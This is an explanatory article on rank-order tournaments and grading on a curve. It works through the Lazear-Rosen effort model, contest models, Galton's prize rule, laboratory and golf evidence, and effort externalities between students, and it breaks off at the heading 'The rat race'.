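# Rank-order tournaments and relative grading: how being judged against peers changes effort

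## What is a rank-order tournament, and how does relative grading differ from absolute grading?

In a rank-order tournament, contestants compete for prizes that are fixed in advance and awarded by finishing place, whatever the margin. Economists worked out the theory around 1980 to explain pay and promotion inside firms. It applies just as well to sales contests, sporting medals and exams marked on a curve. Marking is the easiest example to start with, because a teacher can grade the same scripts against each other and against a fixed standard, then compare the results.

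Suppose ten students sit an exam and score 93, 91, 90, 84, 82, 78, 75, 71, 66 and 58. Under absolute grading, the teacher uses fixed cutoffs. A score of at least 90 earns an A, 80 a B, 70 a C and 60 a D, and anything lower fails. Three students get an A, including the one who scored 90. Under relative grading, or grading on a curve, a student's grade depends on her rank in the class. Say the top two get an A, the next three a B, the next three a C and the last two a D. The student who scored 90 now gets a B. If only one classmate had scored higher, her 90 would have earned an A.

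If the exam is harder and everyone loses 12 points, the best script scores 81. Under the fixed standard nobody gets an A and three students fail, while the curve gives everyone the same grade as before. Nalebuff and Stiglitz (1983), in *Prizes and incentives*, see this as an advantage of the curve, because a fixed scale is very hard to design for a test of unknown difficulty, while percentiles carry over from one course or class to another. But a curve also hides general improvement. If all ten students study more and gain five points each, four of them move up a grade under the fixed standard, but none do on the curve.

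Education researchers often call relative grading "norm-based" and absolute grading "criterion-based". *The relationship between faculty characteristics and the use of norm- and criteria-based grading* (2016) draws on two surveys of American university teachers, from 1993 and 1999, with about 19,000 respondents in total. Twelve percent graded on a curve in all their classes and another 14% in some. These figures are old and probably overstate how many teachers fixed the share of students who could get each grade. The 1999 questionnaire simply asked about "grading on a curve", and a teacher who adds a few points to every score after a hard exam may well call that a curve, even though it doesn't limit how many students can get a high grade.

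### Effort, luck and prizes

Effort, written e, is any costly input that raises expected output, such as hours of revision or care on a production line. In the founding paper, *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981), Lazear and Rosen had in mind the skills that people invest in early in a career. The cost of effort, C(e), rises faster as effort increases, so the tenth hour of revision in a day is harder than the second.

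A teacher or employer usually cannot see effort. She sees output, y, which has luck mixed into it. For contestant i,

yᵢ = eᵢ + εᵢ + η

Here εᵢ is noise, the luck or measurement error that affects each contestant separately, such as a headache on the morning of the exam. Everyone draws noise from the same distribution, with density f and distribution function F, so F(x) is the chance of drawing x or less. The last term, η, is the common shock, luck that affects every contestant's output equally. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* (Green and Stokey, 1983) gives the example of salesmen whose sales all depend on regional conditions that the national office cannot observe. The common shock cancels out when contestants are compared with each other, which is why the harder exam did not change the grades given on a curve.

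A common shock can also multiply effort rather than add to output, as in Nalebuff and Stiglitz's model, where a good year makes each hour of work more productive. Contestants who foresee such a shock will change how hard they work, even though the prizes stay the same. An exam with two unexpectedly hard questions resembles the additive case, while an exam on which studying hardly helps is closer to the multiplicative one. Students who know in advance that studying will hardly help will study less.

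With two contestants, let the winner receive W1 and the loser W2. The difference, W1 − W2, is the prize spread. If P is the chance of winning, a contestant who cares only about the average outcome (economists call such a person risk neutral) wants to make

W2 + P(W1 − W2) − C(e)

as large as possible. The loser's prize arrives in any case, so the spread is what there is to work for.

The effect of effort on P depends on how luck is distributed. Contestant i beats contestant j when her lead in effort is larger than j's lead in luck, that is, when eᵢ − eⱼ > εⱼ − εᵢ. The probability density of that difference in luck is g. Its value at zero, g(0), is called the tie density and measures how much a little extra effort raises the chance of winning an even contest. If each contestant's luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of ten exam points, g(0) is about 0.028, so one extra point's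 worth of effort raises the chance of winning from 50% to a little under 53%. Halving the standard deviation doubles that gain.

Each contestant's best effort depends on what she expects the other to do, so economists look for a symmetric equilibrium, in which identical contestants choose the same effort and neither gains by changing it alone. Each then wins half the time, and Lazear and Rosen point out that the outcome is purely random. This is odd, since both contestants worked only because effort could improve their chances.

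### Four ways to reward performance

Rank is one of several things an employer or teacher can reward. Suppose a worker produces 90 units in an ordinary season and her colleague produces 84. The table shows her pay under four schemes in that season, in a bad season that lowers each worker's output by 12 units, and in a season when she again produces 90 but her colleague produces 92.

| Scheme | Rule | Ordinary season | Bad season | Colleague makes 92 |
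|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | $1 a unit | $90 | $78 | $90 |
| Fixed standard | $100 for 85 units or more, otherwise $60 | $100 | $60 | $100 |
| Rank | $100 for the higher output, $60 for the lower | $100 | $100 | $60 |
| Distance from the group average | $80, plus or minus $2 for each unit above or below the average | $86 | $86 | $78 |

Under a piece rate or a fixed standard, the worker's pay doesn't depend on her colleague's output, but it is exposed to the bad season. The fixed standard is especially harsh, since falling seven units short costs her $40. Pay by rank or by distance from the average protects her from the season but makes her pay depend on her colleague's output. Only pay by distance also depends on the size of the gap between them. If the colleague had made only 60 units, she would still have earned $100 under pay by rank, but her pay by distance would have risen to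 $110.

The total wage bill also differs. When pay depends on rank or distance, the employer in this example pays out $160 every season. Under a fixed standard, both workers can earn the higher sum, or neither. Nalebuff and Stiglitz see it as an advantage of individual schemes that everyone can meet the quota and collect the reward, whereas ranking always puts someone last.

Each scheme has a counterpart in school. A raw percentage mark works like a piece rate. Absolute grading is a fixed standard with several cut-offs, and a curve with fixed shares is a rank-order tournament in which many contestants win identical prizes. Teachers who convert scores into distances from the class mean reward margin as well as place. Unlike wages, grades cost nothing to award, as Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024) point out in *Tournaments with a Standard*, so it makes sense to ask which grading scheme produces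 the most effort. For a firm, more effort may not be worth the prizes needed to get it.

Real schemes often combine relative and absolute grading. Drugov and colleagues describe American university departments where the chair ranks the faculty for raises from a fixed pool, but only those who at least "meet expectations" are eligible. The 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless cars run by the US military's research agency, also combined the two by offering its prize to the fastest car to complete a 142-mile course. The best entry, from Carnegie Mellon University, went 7.32 miles, so no one received the prize, although a pure tournament would have awarded it to that entry.

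### Where rank decides

Economists' most common example is promotion. Green and Stokey note that if a firm has a fixed number of jobs at the next level up, employees have to do better than their peers, not just do well. Sales contests work the same way over a shorter period, with a bonus for whoever sells the most that quarter. Some firms also impose a forced distribution, a rule that makes managers place fixed shares of their staff in each rating.

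The clearest cases in education are law schools that prescribe how many students in a course may receive each grade. A school that prescribes only the average grade gives teachers more discretion, but raising one student's mark still requires lowering someone else's. Harvard's limit on A grades applies only to the top grade. Admission by class rank compares students across a whole school instead of within a course. A Texas law of 1997 promised students in the top tenth of their high-school class a place at a public university in the state, so a student's chances depended on who else attended her school.

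An Olympic running final is a clear example of a rank-order tournament, because the first runner across the line wins gold however slow the race. Setting a world record requires beating a fixed time, and a runner can win the final without coming near it.

### Three models of a contest

In economics, a contest is any situation in which people spend effort to win a prize and cannot recover that effort if they lose. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) divides research on contests into three branches by the rule that decides who wins.

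In a rank-order tournament with noise, each contestant's output is effort plus luck, and the highest output wins, so someone who worked less can still come first. If luck matters enough, each contestant chooses one definite level of effort in equilibrium, which makes the model convenient for studying how effort responds to prizes, rivals or luck.

The all-pay auction is a tournament without luck. The highest effort wins for certain, and everyone bears the cost of their own effort, as if all the bidders at an auction had to pay what they bid. Suppose the prize is worth $100 more than losing, and each unit of effort costs $1. If two contestants both plan on 40 units, either can win by putting in 41. Each keeps having a reason to outdo the other until effort approaches 100, where a contestant who expects to lose does better by putting in nothing. The other then has no reason to work so hard,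 so no fixed level of effort is stable. In equilibrium, contestants choose their effort at random. Nalebuff and Stiglitz show that the chance of a rival's effort falling below a given level equals the cost of that level divided by the value of the prize. Putting in 30 units therefore wins 30% of the time, which is worth $30 on average and costs $30. Every level up to 100 breaks even in the same way, so contestants have no reason to prefer one to another.

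The lottery contest falls between these two. It is also called the Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock, who proposed it in 1980. In the simplest version, each unit of effort works like a raffle ticket, so a contestant's chance of winning equals her share of the total effort. For example, 30 units against 20 win 60% of the time. A more general version raises each effort to a power τ before computing the shares. With τ = 2, the same 30 units win about 69% of the time, and with τ = 0, effort makes no difference. As *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) explains, the lottery becomes an all-pay auction as τ grows without limit.

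The boundaries between these models are not sharp. Drugov and colleagues cite a proof that a standard version of the Tullock contest is equivalent to a tournament in which noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The model with noise usually fits exams and promotions best, because a student who barely revised sometimes beats one who revised more. In a lottery contest or an all-pay auction, someone who makes no effort has practically no chance of winning. Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2014), in *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments*, list this difference among several possible reasons why laboratory subjects do not overspend on effort in tournaments. They leave open which reason is right, and until that is settled, a finding about effort in a laboratory lottery is weak evidence about grading on a curve.

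### From Galton's prizes to the papers of 1981–83

The statistician Francis Galton was the first person to treat prizes for rank as a mathematical problem. In *The most suitable proportion between the values of first and second prizes*, Galton (1902) asked how to divide a sum of money between the two best competitors. He proposed making each prize proportional to its winner's lead over the third-placed competitor, who gets nothing. This method requires knowing the average gaps between first, second and third, and Pearson, in *Life of Francis Galton*, credits him with being the first to study such gaps.

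For 100 competitors whose abilities follow a normal distribution, the accurate gaps are 0.360 standard deviations between first and second and 0.202 between second and third. Dividing the prize money in proportion to the top two competitors' leads over third place, 0.562 and 0.202, gives the winner about 74%. Pearson reports nearly the same split for 10 competitors and for 1,000, so Galton's rule of thumb that the first prize should be three times the second is a good approximation. Among 100 competitors, the gap between the 50th and 51st is only a tenth of the gap between the first two, so a grade boundary drawn through the middle of a large class separates students who hardly differ.

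Galton took the competitors' performances as given, so his prizes could be fair or unfair but could not affect how well anyone performed. Lazear and Rosen therefore found his work of no help. In their 1981 paper, contestants choose their effort after learning the prizes, and a well-chosen gap between the prizes draws the same effort from risk-neutral workers as a piece rate would. Others were working on the problem at the same time. Stiglitz had circulated a paper in 1980, and in 1982 Bengt Holmström studied pay schemes that depend on a worker's own output and the group's average. Green and Stokey extended Lazear and Rosen's comparison to any number of workers who dislike risk, and Nalebuff and Stiglitz asked when it is better to punish the worst performer than to reward the best.

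These works were theoretical. As their main evidence, Lazear and Rosen noted that a vice-president's salary may triple on the day she becomes president, which is puzzling because her skills cannot have tripled overnight. If the salary is a prize, they argued, it need not match what she produces in the new job, because its purpose is to make everyone below her work harder for the chance to win it.

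## How does the Lazear-Rosen model turn a prize spread into effort?

A large salary for the president makes vice-presidents work harder only if extra work improves their chances of promotion. Lazear and Rosen turned this idea into a formula in which effort depends on the prize spread and on how much luck affects who wins. They use the formula to prove that a well-chosen spread produces the same effort as a piece rate.

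### The chance of winning

Take two identical workers, i and j, who each produce e + ε, with no common shock. Worker i wins if her lead in effort is larger than j's lead in luck, εⱼ − εᵢ. Write G(x) for the chance that j's lead in luck comes to less than x. Worker i's chance of winning is then

P = G(eᵢ − eⱼ)

With equal effort, this is G(0), or one half. Worker i therefore chooses her effort to maximize

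W2 + (W1 − W2) G(eᵢ − eⱼ) − C(eᵢ)

One more unit of effort raises her chance of winning by g(eᵢ − eⱼ), the density that goes with G, and winning is worth the spread. She therefore adds effort until the gain from one more unit equals its cost, which is the slope of the cost curve, C′:

(W1 − W2) g(eᵢ − eⱼ) = C′(eᵢ)

Worker j solves the same problem with the roles reversed. In a symmetric equilibrium their efforts are equal, the difference between them is zero, and the condition becomes

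C′(e) = (W1 − W2) g(0)

The marginal cost of effort equals the prize spread times the tie density, so effort rises with both.

Suppose effort costs e²/2, so its marginal cost is e, and each worker's noise is normal with standard deviation σ. The tie density is then 1/(2σ√π), or 0.282 when σ is 1. The 1981 article misprints this formula, and *Rank Order Tournaments*, a set of Clemson University lecture notes on the model, corrects it. When σ is 1 and the spread is 3.54, each worker chooses an effort of 3.54 × 0.282 ≈ 1.

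Neither worker gains by changing her effort if the other stays at 1. If one raises her effort to 1.1, her chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.8%. With a prize spread of 3.54, that adds 0.100 to her expected winnings, but the extra effort costs her 0.105. If she lowers her effort to 0.9 instead, she saves 0.095 in effort costs but loses 0.100 in expected winnings.

Adding 10 to both prizes does not increase effort, because the spread stays the same. The level of the prizes determines whether anyone takes part. With an even chance of either prize, a worker enters only if the average prize, (W1 + W2)/2, at least covers the cost of the effort she expects to make, which is 0.5 in the example. A fixed wage is the special case with no spread. It can attract workers, but in this model it gives them no reason to make any effort.

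### Which prizes would an employer choose?

So far the prizes have been arbitrary. To find out which ones a firm would offer, Lazear and Rosen assume that each unit of output is worth V and that firms compete for workers until they make no profit on average. The two prizes then use up the value of what the two workers are expected to produce, so that

Ve = (W1 + W2)/2

Under the zero-profit condition, the average prize equals Ve, so a worker can expect to be left with Ve − C(e) after the cost of her effort. A firm that offers less than the maximum will lose its workers to a rival, so competition pushes every firm towards the prize spread that maximizes this amount. At the maximum, C′(e) = V, which means effort is efficient: the last unit costs the worker exactly what it adds to the value of output.

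A piece rate leads to the same condition more directly. A worker who earns r per unit works until C′(e) = r, and competition for workers drives r up to V. So if workers care only about their average pay, the best tournament and the best piece rate produce the same effort, average output and average pay.

If V is 1 in the example, efficient effort and the average prize are both 1. A spread of 3.54 around that average makes the winner's prize 2.77 and the loser's prize −0.77. After the cost of effort, a worker gets 0.5 on average, the same as under a piece rate of 1.

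A firm that raised the spread to 5 would get more effort, 1.41 per worker, and could raise average pay to 1.41. But that effort would cost each worker 0.99, leaving only 0.42, so workers would do better elsewhere. An employer with no competitors doesn't have to worry about losing workers. The Clemson notes show that it still wants an effort of 1, because that maximizes the surplus, but it keeps the surplus for itself. Here it would cut both prizes by 0.5, to 2.27 and −1.27. The spread stays the same, so effort does too, and average pay only covers the cost of that effort.

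Lazear and Rosen proved that paying workers by rank can produce the same effort as paying them by output, and pointed out that a suitable bonus for meeting a fixed standard does too. Their basic model therefore gives no reason to prefer a tournament to the alternatives. The reasons to prefer one come from features outside that model, such as workers who dislike risk, common shocks, and output that is harder to measure than rank.

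### Pay as a gamble

Lazear and Rosen rearrange the two prizes to give another way of looking at them:

W1 = Ve + V/(2g(0))

W2 = Ve − V/(2g(0))

Each worker receives the value of her expected output, Ve, and pays an entry fee of V/(2g(0)). The winner gets her own fee back and takes the loser's. In the example the fee is 1.77, so the winner receives 1 + 1.77 and the loser 1 − 1.77. The gamble is fair because, with even chances, each worker's average gain or loss from the fees is zero. Each worker puts in effort to raise her own chance of winning.

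Other economists of the time had instead proposed treating such a fee as a bond, which a worker gets back if her employer finds her work satisfactory. She works to recover her own money, and everyone who performs well can do so. In a tournament, however, one of the two contestants always loses the fee, even if both have worked equally hard.

In the model, pay therefore equals output on average but almost never for an individual worker. The two workers have the same expected output before the contest, yet one will earn 2.77 and the other will owe 0.77. Their actual outputs will differ, but a worker's output would match the prize only by coincidence.

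Few employers could collect a negative prize from a worker, even if the contest covers a whole career, as in the original paper, where W2 is what a worker earns over her lifetime if she loses. If the firm in the example cannot charge the loser, any tournament it runs will lose money, because every extra unit of spread costs it 0.5 per worker in prizes and brings in only 0.28 in output. A real firm can more easily afford a tournament, since workers usually produce something even without special effort, and the firm can hold back part of that to pay for the winner's prize.

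### Why there has to be enough luck

If the standard deviation of the noise in the example doubles to 2, the tie density halves, and effort under the old spread falls to 0.5. The firm can restore effort to its earlier level by doubling the spread. With less noise, a smaller spread is enough, but if there is too little noise, the equilibrium no longer holds.

The table gives the efficient prizes for the example at four levels of luck. The last two columns compare what a worker can expect from matching her rival's effort of 1 with what she can expect from making no effort.

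| Standard deviation of noise | Tie density | Spread | Winner's prize | Loser's prize | Competing | Giving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.141 | 7.09 | 4.54 | −2.54 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.282 | 3.54 | 2.77 | −0.77 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.564 | 1.77 | 1.89 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 1.410 | 0.71 | 1.35 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

At a standard deviation of 0.2, a worker who makes no effort almost certainly loses, but she still receives 0.65. Competing leaves her with only 0.50, net of effort. The condition C′(e) = (W1 − W2)g(0) still holds at an effort of 1, but it only rules out gains from small changes in effort, and here she gains by cutting her effort to zero.

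It is also not an equilibrium for both workers to give up, because luck matters so little that either could then win almost certainly with a modest effort. The contest now resembles an all-pay auction, in which no fixed level of effort is stable. In this example, that happens when the standard deviation falls below about 0.29. A firm with a standard deviation of 0.2 could keep both workers in the contest by cutting the spread to about 0.49, but effort would then be only 0.69, so the firm would do better to pay a piece rate.

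Lazear and Rosen acknowledged the problem in a footnote, writing that "contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor," and then assumed that an equilibrium exists. Later theorists have mostly had to make a similar assumption. *Nice guys don't always finish last* (2020) lists five papers from 1981 to 2018 that acknowledge the need for sufficiently dispersed noise. *Robust Tournaments* (2025) guarantees an equilibrium by restricting the noise distribution. The restriction depends on how high the density peaks, how much it rises and falls, and how many opponents there are.

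For a given set of prizes, a more accurate exam or appraisal raises effort, but only up to a point. Past that point, contestants who expect a rival to work hard are better off not trying. Real people may not always behave this way, and laboratory subjects are surprisingly reluctant to give up.

### What the model makes of executive pay

If a president's salary is a prize, as Lazear and Rosen argued, it makes her and everyone who competes with her for the job more productive over their entire working lives. The firm also has to keep paying that salary after she wins, because cutting it would give the next generation of vice-presidents less to work for.

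The jump in salary on promotion is weak evidence for the model, though. The spread that the model prescribes depends on the tie density, and nobody outside a firm (and probably nobody inside it) knows how much luck goes into choosing its president, so almost any pay gap is consistent with the model for some amount of luck. The model more sharply implies that losers should earn less than they produce, since the prizes have to add up to total output, but we can't tell from the salary jump alone whether they do.

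Lazear and Rosen also raise a rival explanation for the jump in pay on promotion. In their basic model the contestants are identical and the winner is merely lucky. But if "luck" includes a lasting talent that nobody could observe at the start, winning is evidence of that talent. Other firms would want to hire the winner, and her employer might have to raise her pay to keep her. Her salary would then jump even if nobody had worked harder for the prize.

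The model also does not cover how hard the president works once she has the job. Her prize is fixed, and in a one-period contest she has nothing left to win. A firm that wants effort from her has to offer another incentive, such as a bonus that depends on profits.

To test the theory properly, researchers need to observe both the prizes and the effort. They can rarely observe either in companies, so the early tests used students and professional golfers.

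### Students who choose a number

Bull, Schotter and Weigelt ran the first laboratory test in *Tournaments and Piece Rates* (1987). They recruited 225 economics students at New York University for ten experiments, nine with 12 rounds and one with 25. In the tournaments, students played in pairs, and each chose a number from 0 to 100 to represent effort. Higher numbers cost more, as shown in a table the students could consult. Each student's total was the chosen number plus a random number, and the student with the larger total won the higher prize.

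The design follows the model closely enough that its prediction can be worked out in one line. The random numbers were spread evenly between −a and a, which makes the tie density 1/(2a). With an effort cost of e²/c, the condition C′(e) = (W1 − W2)g(0) becomes 2e/c = (W1 − W2)/(2a), so predicted effort is

e = c(W1 − W2)/(4a)

The random numbers covered a range of 80, so a was 40. In an even contest, each extra unit of effort therefore added about 1.25 percentage points to the chance of winning.

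The prediction did well on average. In the three experiments that tested it with identical contestants, mean effort had moved close to the predicted level by the last round. When Bull and colleagues changed the prizes and costs in a way that left predicted effort unchanged, actual effort hardly changed either. Mean effort was also about the same in the one experiment that used a piece rate, as the equivalence result implies. The theory did worse with unequal contestants because those with higher costs worked harder than it predicted.

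The model predicts that identical contestants all choose the same effort, but the students' individual choices varied widely. The variance of effort in each of the nine tournaments was more than three times the variance under the piece rate. An employer who used this tournament would get about the right amount of effort in total, but some workers would exert themselves far too much and others would do very little. This is wasteful because each additional unit of effort costs a worker more than the last, so the same total would cost less if the workers shared it evenly.

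Small losses from mistakes have been suggested as a reason for the scatter, but they can't be the whole explanation. In the numerical example above, a worker whose effort is 10% off her best choice loses about 0.005, or 1% of what she stands to gain, but a worker on a piece rate loses the same amount for the same mistake. A tournament also requires her to guess what her rival will do, and Bull and colleagues' follow-up experiments suggest that this guessing contributes to the scatter. Suspicions that the opponent would stray from the equilibrium affected the scatter, while extra information made no significant difference.

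In a seminar presentation on the experiment, Preuß, Schweda and Worch criticize the complicated cost table and the large role of chance, and note that the study mentions no check on whether the students understood the rules. Confusion could well account for some of the scatter, though it would have to be worse in tournaments than under a piece rate. That is plausible, since a tournament is the harder problem.

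Effort also depends on whether people chose to compete. In *Self-Selection and the Efficiency of Tournaments*, Eriksson, Teyssier and Villeval (2009) let subjects choose between a tournament and a piece rate. Those who chose the tournament worked harder on average than people who had been assigned to it, and their effort varied much less. Students on a compulsory course graded on a curve cannot avoid the contest, as a salesman might by looking for another job, so their situation is closer to the imposed tournament, where effort varied widely.

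The equality of average effort also doesn't show that an employer would get the same effort from the best possible tournament as from the best possible piece rate. *Incentives and compensation schemes* points out that Bull and colleagues and several later experimenters chose the terms of each pay scheme so that predicted effort would be the same. They tested whether people respond to given prizes as the theory predicts.

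### Luck with a long tail

The model also implies that the distribution of luck shouldn't affect effort, provided the employer adjusts the prizes accordingly. Song and Houser (2023), in *Asymmetric shocks in contests*, tested this with 336 students at George Mason University, who competed in groups of three for 20 rounds, with new opponents in each. Each student chose a number from 1 to 100, and a random draw was added to it. In half the sessions the draw was symmetric, with every value from −50 to 50 equally likely. In the other half it was skewed, so that most draws were moderately good, none could add more than about 33 points, and a rare bad one could subtract up to 67. Olympic athletes face similar luck, since they seldom do far better than usual but may fall.

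Skewed luck bunches contestants near the top, so a little extra effort decides the contest more often and a smaller spread induces the same effort. In contests where the best of three contestants won a prize, Song and Houser set the spread at 10,000 tokens for symmetric luck and 5,775 for skewed luck, at 2,000 tokens to the dollar. They also ran versions in which the worst of the three paid a penalty. The model predicts an effort of 80 in all four treatments.

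With a prize for the best, average effort was 64.7 under symmetric luck and 63.7 under skewed luck. With a penalty for the worst, the averages were 63.6 and 62.9. The differences are not statistically significant, so the prediction that adjusted prizes cancel out the effect of the luck's shape held up. But students put in about a fifth less effort than the model predicted. Their effort also varied as widely as that of Bull and colleagues' students. In the contests with a prize for the best, many chose numbers below 11 or above 90.

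The treatment with skewed luck and a prize for the best is very close to the point where the equilibrium breaks down. If the other two choose 80, a contestant can expect 6,120 tokens from choosing 80 and 6,070 from choosing 1. If the others choose even slightly more than 80, her best response is to drop to 1.

Hardly anyone gave up. In the last round, Song and Houser asked the students what they thought their opponents had chosen. Fourteen of the 90 in this treatment believed that both opponents had chosen more than 80. Of those 14, 12 had still chosen more than 65 themselves, and only two had chosen less than 20. Perhaps the 12 enjoyed competing, or had not worked out that giving up would pay better. Either way, too little luck may threaten real tournaments less than the theory implies, at least when contestants are as evenly matched as these were.

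*Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?* (Miller, Petrie and Segal, 2019) reports a field experiment in which workers did real work instead of choosing a number to represent effort, and could stop after a minimum time. Most stayed longer even with no financial incentive, and a tournament prize raised work time and effort by over 80%. A piece rate had a similar effect, which again fits the equivalence result. But so did a tournament with a lower prize, which is harder to reconcile with a model in which effort rises with the spread.

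### Do golfers play better for more money?

Professional golf offers real stakes and published scores. In *Do Tournaments Have Incentive Effects?*, Ehrenberg and Bognanno (1990) studied 39 tournaments on the 1984 US men's PGA tour. Total prize money ranged from about $200,000 to $800,000, but almost every tournament divided it the same way, with 18% for the winner, 10.8% for second place and 6.8% for third. The differences between lower places were tiny. Finishing 22nd instead of 23rd was worth 0.1% of the total.

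Ehrenberg and Bognanno found that golfers' scores over a four-round tournament were 1.1 strokes lower, and therefore better, when the prize money was $100,000 higher. This estimate controls for course difficulty, weather, the player's season average and the quality of the field. Almost all of the improvement came in the last two rounds. Ehrenberg and Bognanno suggest that effort in golf is largely concentration, which becomes hard to maintain only when players tire.

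Because the tournaments all divided their prize money in the same way, more prize money always meant a larger spread, and this comparison cannot separate the two. The last round makes it possible to isolate the spread, because players in the same tournament have different amounts at stake. A player who starts the round in third place has far more to gain or lose from moving one place than a player in twentieth. Ehrenberg and Bognanno calculated how much money each player had at stake, in some versions allowing for how closely the others were bunched around him. On most of these measures, players whose stakes were one standard deviation above average scored between 1.0 and 1.7 strokes lower in that round.

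This held only for "exempt" players, whose recent wins guaranteed them entry to the following year's tournaments. The others also had to finish among the season's top 125 earners to secure entry for the next year, so the prize money in any one tournament understated what they were playing for. That explanation is reasonable, but it is also possible that better players respond more to money.

The statistics are less solid than the headline figure suggests. All the players in a tournament share the same prize fund, so the study has thousands of scores but only 39 levels of prize money. When Ehrenberg and Bognanno averaged the scores within each tournament, the effect stayed the same size but fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A different correction left it significant for exempt players only. The last-round results also depend on a statistical adjustment, made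 because a player's stakes reflect how well he has been playing. Without it, many of the estimates change sign. The adjustment is right in principle, but the estimates are so sensitive to it that the findings need support from other data.

Ehrenberg and Bognanno (1990), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournaments Revisited*, found the same pattern on the European men's tour of 1987. Orszag (1994), in *A new look at incentive effects and golf tournaments*, could not reproduce the results for the 1992 season. Frick and Simmons (2007), in *The allocation of rewards in athletic contests*, report his explanation that television and press coverage had grown since the 1980s and made players more nervous. They also mention a study of the women's tour in 2000 in which scores got worse as prize money rose.

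If Orszag is right about nerves, a larger prize may still make golfers try harder without making them play better, so scores would be a poor measure of effort. But he offered this explanation after seeing the result, and it could be used to explain away almost any failure of the theory in golf. It is at least as likely that the effect is small and that one season of a few dozen tournaments is too little data to measure it precisely.

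Results from running are hard to interpret because good runners can choose races with large prizes. Frick and Simmons describe a study of 115 races in the south-eastern United States in which doubling the prize spread was associated with times about 4% faster. In a second study, of 135 races, the effect of prizes disappeared once the researchers accounted for each runner's recent record, which suggests that big prizes attracted fast runners rather than making anyone faster. In a third, on city marathons, a similar correction removed the effect of total prize money but not that of the spread. Frick and Simmons conclude from research on several sports that the amount of prize money mainly affects who enters, while the way organizers divide it affects how hard people try. This matches Lazear and Rosen's model, in which the level of the prizes governs entry and the spread governs effort.

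## What does one contestant's effort do to the others?

A golfer who concentrates harder in the last round improves his own chance of first prize and worsens everyone else's, even if he does nothing to sabotage them. Economists call an uncompensated side effect on others an externality, so the effect of one person's effort on the reward others can expect is an effort externality. In an even contest between two people, the rival's expected loss is exactly as large as the expected gain to the person making the effort.

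In Lazear and Rosen's model, worker i wins with probability G(eᵢ − eⱼ), so worker j wins with probability 1 − G(eᵢ − eⱼ). When both exert the same effort, an extra unit of effort by i raises i's expected prize by (W1 − W2)g(0) and lowers j's by the same amount. In the earlier example with a spread of 3.54, a worker who raises her effort from 1 to 1.1 adds 0.100 to her expected winnings at a cost of 0.105. Her rival, whose effort is unchanged, loses 0.100, so together they are worse off by 0.105. Under a piece rate of 1, the extra effort would also earn her 0.100 and cost her 0.105, but her colleague would lose nothing. A larger contest spreads the loss over more rivals, but if the prizes are fixed, their losses still add up to her gain.

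For given prizes, the two workers together receive

W1 + W2 − C(eᵢ) − C(eⱼ)

which is largest when neither makes any effort. In the example the average prize is 1, so each worker ends up with 0.5 if both choose an effort of 1, and with 1 if both do nothing. They would both like to agree to do nothing, but each would then be tempted to cheat. Against a rival who makes no effort, a worker does best with an effort of about 0.84. That raises her chance of winning to 72% and her expected payoff to 1.44, and leaves the rival with 0.21. Lazear and Rosen rule out such agreements by assuming that contestants do not communicate or collude.

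### Two students and one top grade

A game with only two levels of effort shows the same conflict. Two equally able students compete for one top grade, worth 10. Studying lowers a student's payoff by 3. If both study or neither does, each has an even chance of the grade, but if only one studies, that student gets it with probability 0.9.

If both students slack, each can expect 5. If only one studies, she can expect 9 − 3 = 6, and her classmate's expected payoff falls to 1. If both study, each can expect 5 − 3 = 2. Studying is the better choice whatever the other does, since 6 is more than 5 and 2 is more than 1. So both study, and both do worse than if they had slacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Studying raises a student's expected payoff by 4, before subtracting 3 for the effort, and lowers her classmate's by the same 4.

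Now suppose the teacher gives the top grade to anyone who meets a fixed standard, and a student meets it with probability 0.9 if she studies and 0.5 if she doesn't. Studying is then worth 9 − 3 = 6 to her and not studying is worth 5, whatever her classmate does. Both students study again, but each gets 6, which is 4 more than under the curve.

Part of that improvement comes from assuming that a top grade is still worth 10 when more students get one. The curve gives one top grade, while the standard gives 1.8 on average. That assumption is reasonable for a driving licence, which is just as useful however many other people pass, but much less so if students want the grade because an employer will hire the best graduate.

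Suppose two students compete for a single job worth 10. The employer sees only who met the standard, and tosses a coin if both or neither did. If only one student studies, she gets the job with probability 0.7, because she beats her classmate outright 45% of the time and wins a coin toss another 25% of the time. The students still compete under absolute grading, since one student's studying lowers the other's chance of getting the job. But the competition is weaker than under relative grading, because the employer can't see which of two successful students did better.

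| What is at stake | Neither studies | Only she studies | Only her classmate studies | Both study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One top grade, by rank | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| A top grade for everyone who meets the standard | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| One job, with only the standard visible | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The table gives one student's expected payoff. In the last row, studying adds 2 to her payoff but the effort subtracts 3, so neither student studies. If the effort subtracted only 1.5, both would study for the job and end up with 3.5 each, instead of the 5 each would get if neither studied. If the employer could see their marks as well as their grades, she could pick the student with the higher mark. The students would then face the game in the first row, even though their teacher had never ranked them.

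### When the effort is worth having

So far, effort has only affected who gets the prize, but in a firm it also produces output for the employer. At the efficient spread in Lazear and Rosen's model, the last unit of effort produces output worth V, costs the worker V, and shifts V in expected prizes to her from her rival. The shift in prizes cancels out between the two workers, and the output covers the cost of the effort, so the effort is not wasted.

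The firm pays the prizes out of what the workers produce, so an agreement among them to do nothing would raise their payoffs only until the firm realized it had no output to sell. Effort that looks like a loss to the contestants when the prizes are taken as given can therefore be part of an arrangement that leaves them better off than a fixed wage with no effort.

If the spread between prizes is too large, contestants work past the point where extra effort is worth what it produces, and the externality becomes harmful. Competition for workers discourages firms from setting such a spread, but in many contests no organizer faces that pressure. For example, no one sets how much more a graduate of the best university will earn than a graduate of the second best, and students cannot easily avoid competing for the difference.

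Whether the extra studying is worthwhile for the two students depends on who benefits from what they learn. If studying also gives each student knowledge worth 2 to herself, both will study under the curve and each will end up with 4, less than the 5 she would have had if neither had studied. If the knowledge is worth more than 3 to her, she would study without any contest. A contest is more useful when the benefit goes to someone else. A medical student's future patients may gain far more from her studying than she loses by doing it, and competition for a top grade may get her to study.

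### The rat race

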